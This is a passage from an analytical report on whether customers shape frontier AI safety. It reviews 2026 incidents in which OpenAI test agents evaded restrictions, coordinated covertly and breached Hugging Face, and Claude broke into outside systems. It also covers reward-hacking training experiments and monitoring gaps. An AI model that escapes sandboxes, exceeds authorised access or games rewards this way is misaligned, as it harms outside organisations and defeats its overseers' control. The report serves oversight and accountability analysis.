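Anthropic also helps shape customers' checks by working with the Cloud Security Alliance on controls for the AI industry and on due diligence based on them. Its engineers know things about AI that a bank's purchasing staff don't, so their help may improve the due diligence questions. But Anthropic has little reason to suggest a question that would lose it a sale. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem. It requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

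## What the incident record shows about customers' influence

In 2026 several AI models broke into other organisations' computer systems, often while their developers were testing how well the models could hack. The developers' customers kept their data and service, but if customers have much influence on frontier safety, we would still expect some of them to have demanded changes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

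Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult hacking problems, running many copies of each as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were not supposed to access the internet or contact one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

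Hugging Face detected the attack and made it public on 16 July. It had also told law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its tests the next day and admitted it publicly on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

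OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May one of its teams saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand how serious the messages were. Staff closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the affected system and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

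The best-documented demands came from Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and for details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). A month later, OpenAI published a technical report that at least partly met the request for details.

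Business customers mostly got advice about their own use of AI. Crosman (2026) noted in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* that the attack had not directly affected the financial industry but was a warning to banks that use AI agents. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, the Cloud Security Alliance advises companies to limit their agents' permissions, monitor the agents and rehearse for accidents. Following this advice makes a bank safer from its own agents but does not involve asking OpenAI to change anything.

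The attack also showed that OpenAI's July tests lacked safeguards it used elsewhere. They ran without the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, and without the monitoring of models' reasoning that OpenAI already used on most of its internal coding agents. In a later test, adding the ChatGPT instructions and software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

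OpenAI thus protected the models it sold better than a model it only tested, as we would expect from the travel agency model. Testers have a good reason to turn some safeguards off, because a filter that blocks hacking hides how well a model can hack. But that doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the test, since monitoring doesn't have to affect the model's score.

### The other incidents

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude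 reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The earliest of these break-ins happened in April. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations on 27 July but reached only two, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's prospectus later described four models that had accessed real systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model gained administrator access and read someone's personal data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters story, calls these failures previously undisclosed. But like the July cases, they happened because a testing partner mistakenly left the internet connected, so some may be the same incidents, now described in more detail.

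Four incidents can be compared in most respects:

| Case | Who was harmed | Who found it | Time to public disclosure | Main corrective step | Customer demand in published accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, and accounts on four other services | Hugging Face | 5 days by the victim, 10 by OpenAI | Training pause, stronger isolation, wider monitoring | None |
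| Claude breaks into three organisations, from April | The three organisations | Anthropic | About 3 months or more after the first break-in, 6 days after Anthropic had found all three | Halt to tests, new rules for outside testers | None |
| Claude takes unauthorised actions online in a UK government test, reported in August | No victim named by Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute | Date of event not given | New rules for outside testers | None |
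| An OpenAI research model uses an outside chatbot, September | No victim reported | OpenAI | 5 days | 11-day pause, two separate blocks on such access | None |

The September case shows that OpenAI's changes had cut detection time from weeks to minutes, but stopping the model still took too long. The company's new monitoring flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours. In August, OpenAI had announced that staff should pause an activity that triggers its most serious kind of alert if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

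Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had bypassed a paywall to read vote-related statistics from the US state of Georgia, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) mentions a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. Every major AI lab reported cyber incidents over the summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

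By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

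### What the developers gave up

Both companies also delayed some of their own work for safety reasons. A developer gives something up when it delays work, so a delay is stronger evidence of its priorities than a statement of concern.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI gave two reasons: the Hugging Face attack, and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic gives its own list of pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The largest training runs, the release of Astra and the work of Anthropic's product engineers were all affected:

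| Step | Length | Stated reason | Effect on customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning | 2 weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Work on their products continued |
| OpenAI slows Astra | 25 days from the announcement until OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | OpenAI's own frontier safety policy | A later model, with more interruptions |
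| OpenAI pauses training again | 11 days, to 1 October | The September incident | None reported |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No October release | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No upgrade in October |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its training tasks | About a month from April | Flawed tasks were multiplying | None reported |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers | From April; most teams had finished by early summer | Exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | Most new features had to wait |
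| Anthropic pauses riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some | The July incidents | None reported |
| Anthropic delays training a new base model | More than a month | Risk of theft | None reported |

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

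Neither company has published its full costs. OpenAI refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring $100 million of computing would cost about $20 million.

The engineers' time cost Anthropic little compared with what it earned. If each engineer cost $600,000 a year (an invented figure), three months of work by 150 of them would cost $22.5 million, which Anthropic earned about every three hours in the third quarter. The features they did not build were probably a larger loss.

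Even a short pause can be expensive when developers are competing for commercial leadership. In Gan's model, a developer that arrives two weeks after two equal rivals has a 32.5% chance of winning that leadership instead of 33.3%. If leadership were worth $1 trillion, the drop would cost the developer about $8 billion in expected value. The pause probably cost OpenAI less, because it continued other research during that time and Anthropic also slowed some of its work.

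The published reasons for these steps do not include a request from a business customer. OpenAI's frontier safety policy required it to slow Astra until it had the right safeguards, and a White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic started moving its engineers in April, months before it found the break-ins, because its Mythos model had become a target for well-funded attackers and its staff were using many more AI agents.

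Customers still benefited from that effort, because the engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy, and Anthropic reduced the number of accounts that could reach customers' data or the model's weights. Delaying the new base model also served overlapping interests. Safeguards against theft protect the public from a thief who would remove the model's restrictions, but they also protect Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company had a business reason to pay for them.

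Customers didn't lose existing services during the OpenAI pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued, and Exame notes that the September changes affected research systems separate from those customers use. A developer can pause research without breaking a contract, so we can't infer from these pauses whether it would interrupt a service that customers had paid for.

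OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that Astra's safety checks may slow, pause or stop customers' legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but if a company's own software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI accepted this inconvenience for customers to protect people its model might attack, which is hard to explain as a response to customer pressure.

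### Did haste cause the incidents?

There is older evidence that launch dates can shorten safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet its May launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models, compared with months for GPT-4, and linked the change to competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

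These reports support the part of the race hypothesis about time pressure, but neither links that pressure to a business contract. OpenAI presented GPT-4o largely as an upgrade for ChatGPT users, including free users, and announced it the day before Google's developer conference. Competition for consumers and publicity could explain the rush just as well.

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a weaker example. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define its next level of safeguards before it reached the level Opus 4 required. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old promise and that its current policy defined dangerous capabilities for the next level. That policy lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised. The company dropped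 a commitment before a launch, but nothing in this account suggests it shortened a test.

The clearest admission that a developer moved too fast for safety in 2026 is about training rather than testing. By that spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Some were impossible to complete honestly, and others rewarded a model for cheating. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the tasks it was using. Even after it overhauled its checks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

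Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the July break-ins. To test their effect, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks and then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model would break out of its test environment and attack other systems to get a high score. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations. The experiment shows that training on flawed tasks can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in July.

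Anthropic doesn't say why it was making tasks so quickly, but its draft prospectus suggests a reason. Wang and Soni quote the company's view that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier, and report that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Customers who pay for better models may have encouraged Anthropic to train faster than it could check, without anyone asking it to be careless. This fits the race hypothesis better than any other evidence in these incidents. Each step is plausible, but nobody has documented a decision that connects them.

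OpenAI's case is harder to blame on a launch, because the main model was never meant for release. The test itself was part of the cause, because the agents kept looking for ways around problems they could not solve. The test had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI restarted its tests within days of the July outage, which suggests it wanted to get on with the work, but it attributes the mistake to poor communication between teams. Haste and disorganisation can look similar from outside, and many companies have both problems.

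The immediate cause of Anthropic's break-ins was that neither the company nor its partner verified that the test systems were offline before testing began. Checking would have taken little time, so even a company racing its competitors could have done it.

### Who drove the response?

Most of the disclosures did not begin with a customer. Hugging Face found the attack, which led OpenAI to admit responsibility. Anthropic says it searched its own records because of OpenAI's admission, and that review followed within two days. Competition may have helped, since a developer that is slow to look for similar failures risks having someone else announce them first.

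Outside investigators also had influence. The UK AI Security Institute reported the August incident from its own test. METR and Redwood published a long analysis of the Hugging Face attack and later found weaknesses that OpenAI had to address. The evidence for government pressure is weaker. As far as the official's account shows, OpenAI told the White House about Astra after deciding to delay it, so that conversation does not explain the decision.

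Staff had some influence on what the companies said in public. Many employees and some senior leaders at Anthropic signed a letter calling for a coordinated slowdown of frontier development, and Axios reports that all the frontier companies had joined such a letter. Anthropic's managers may also have worried about losing researchers, but the company doesn't give that as a reason for any particular pause.

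Fear of losing business customers probably played a part too. OpenAI and Anthropic both stressed that the safeguards on their public models would have prevented the incidents, which would reassure worried customers. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic also says it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI. Yet Wang and Soni report that Anthropic calls the returns on safety investment unclear in the same document, and that it did not disclose how much it spends. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work.

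Anthropic also warned investors that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning is about what customers might do, and it concerns a political dispute rather than the break-ins. It shows that Anthropic's managers think about customers' trust, but not that a customer changed a safety decision.

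In the dispute over data retention for Fable, by comparison, customers had their own records at stake, and they changed Anthropic's plans within three months. Those who helped with the redesign included a quarter of the Fortune 100, as well as Mastercard, Visa and KPMG, according to Help Net Security.

No published account describes a similar effort by customers after the break-ins. The banks could, for example, have asked for proof that test systems were offline or for the right to see the results of outside reviews. The lack of such accounts fits the prediction that customers react mainly when their own data or service suffers. But the banks may have been satisfied with the developers' response, or have raised their concerns privately.

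The causes therefore differed from case to case. OpenAI made its disclosure because the victim had found out, and Anthropic made its own because OpenAI had. OpenAI's own policy best explains the delay to Astra, although the Hugging Face attack must have made that policy harder to ignore. Fear of theft is the most likely reason for Anthropic's security work in April. Concern for business trust may have made all these steps easier to approve, but none visibly depended on a customer's demand.

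### Why a careful developer can look worse

The developers wrote much of this record themselves. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The first message between agents dates from 12 May, so that investigation covered seven days of an incident that lasted about ten weeks. OpenAI's technical report covers the earlier events, but outsiders have less independent evidence about why managers missed the warnings, where commercial pressure would be most likely to show.

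A developer also finds more incidents when it looks harder. Anthropic's six bad runs were about one in every 23,500 it checked. If a less careful rival had the same number of bad runs but reviewed a random 1% of its records, it would have about a 94% chance of finding none of them. If the victims hadn't noticed either, the rival could honestly tell customers it knew of no break-ins.

Counting disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to choose a supplier. A bank that dropped Anthropic for reporting three break-ins and moved to this rival would be no safer, and it would have given both companies a reason not to look for incidents. The lack of mass cancellations after July may have had one good effect, because developers that report problems without losing customers have less reason to hide later ones. Customers who want to reward care could ask how many test runs a developer reviewed and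 who checked the review.

Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents* warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases make it more likely that the problem is wider, but they don't show which developer has the highest rate of accidents. To compare rates, outsiders would need the number of runs at each company, the share of them it checked, and a common definition of an incident.

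Part of the record is also missing because enterprise contracts are confidential. A bank may have threatened in August to cancel its contract unless OpenAI improved its test systems, and neither side would have had to disclose it. Standard data-breach clauses would not have required the developers to tell customers about these incidents, because the attacks did not affect customers' data. Customers without a clause requiring broader notice probably learned of the incidents from the news.

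The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its new model even as it raced to meet growing demand. The delay had not been public before the company disclosed it to investors in its prospectus. Investors can sue over important omissions from a prospectus, but customers have no comparable right to a full account of a developer's safety failures unless they negotiate one.
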